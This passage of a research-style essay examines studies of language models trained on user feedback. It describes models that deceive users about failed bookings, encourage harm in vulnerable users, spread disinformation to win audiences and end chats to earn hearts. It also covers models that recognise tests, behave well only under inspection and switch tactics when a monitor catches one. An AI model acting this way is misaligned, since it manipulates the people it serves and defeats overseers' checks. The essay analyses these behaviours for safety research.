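Other researchers have trained models on people's reactions, real or simulated, without telling them to manipulate anyone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used four settings:

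| Setting | How a harmful reply wins approval |
|---|---|
| Therapy | The user already wants to do something harmful and likes encouragement |
| Political questions | The user likes strong agreement |
| Booking a ticket | The user can't see that the booking failed and believes it succeeded |
| Advice on a risky action | The user takes the action, enjoys it and gives later replies a higher rating |

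The model learned harmful behaviour in all four settings within a few rounds of training. Only the advice setting rewards the model for changing what the user does outside the conversation, and the researchers acknowledge that its feedback is unrealistic. The settings also differ in topic and length, so we can't tell how much each path contributes by comparing them. A cleaner test would be to retrain the model on the advice setting with ratings that don't depend on whether the user took the action.

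One result does come from changing a single thing. Williams and colleagues trained a model with therapy users of whom only 2% were vulnerable, then gave it two users who were almost identical except for their described character. It encouraged the harmful behaviour only in the vulnerable one. An agent would be expected to behave this way if it had what Everitt and colleagues call a response incentive on the user's vulnerability. A tester who measures only the average change across users could miss this difference. The trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

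Blocking one way of gaining approval could also lead a model to use another. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk users out of travelling. Both tactics follow the same path, from the reply through the user's beliefs to the rating, but the second model detected only the lying.

Competition for an audience can have similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. Harmful content became more common in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. For example, one version of Qwen won 57.5% of its social media contests against the untrained model, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.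 But one version of Llama won 52.4% of its contests while its disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

The path from text to audience choice to reward therefore includes the effects of both legitimate appeal and false claims, and the experiment doesn't separate them. In the sales task, false descriptions rose only from 2.3% to 2.6% of Llama's pitches, too small an increase to explain why it won 55.9% of contests. Real people also preferred the trained model's pitches, in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. Removing the false claims from the pitches and repeating the contests would show how much those claims contributed to the wins.

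*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a Meta experiment with real users. Users were randomly assigned to one of three versions of a chatbot, trained with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on earning "Love" reactions, a heart that users can attach to a reply. Each version answered at least a million prompts. Love reactions rose from about one reply in a thousand at zero weight, by 9.7% at 0.1 and 28% at 0.3. Replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8%, because users often give a heart at the end of a conversation. The 0.3 version sometimes said goodbye when the user didn't want to stop.

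Because the assignment was random, the experiment gives the total effect of the training on real reactions. This total combines the effects of a warmer tone, the well-timed goodbyes and any change in users' moods. The experiment also doesn't show whether users changed in any lasting way. During training, the reward came from a model that predicted reactions from past conversations, so a reply's effect on a user could not alter that reply's reward. Users changed by the new chatbot could affect the reward only if Meta later trained a new prediction model on their reactions. A test for an incentive to change users would have to include that second round of training.

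### Models that suspect a test

A further weakness of all the tests on language models is that the model may recognise the test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy institute article, cites 2026 measurements by the UK AI Security Institute for Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. In December, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

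If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, changing a link won't change its behavior, and it will appear to lack the incentive. Smith and colleagues, who didn't control for this, note that suspicion could also make a model act with less restraint if it expects no real consequences. Reading the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion helps only when the suspicion appears there.

Training can even reward a system for passing a simulated check. The black-box search in Langlois and Everitt's example learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw outside it, although nothing in its training required it to understand that a supervisor was watching. Retraining such a system wouldn't remove the problem, because its best policy includes behaving well under inspection. A tester would have to compare how it behaves in the simulation and in reality. Randomised trials in live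 use, like Meta's, allow that comparison, but they expose real users to whatever the system has learned.
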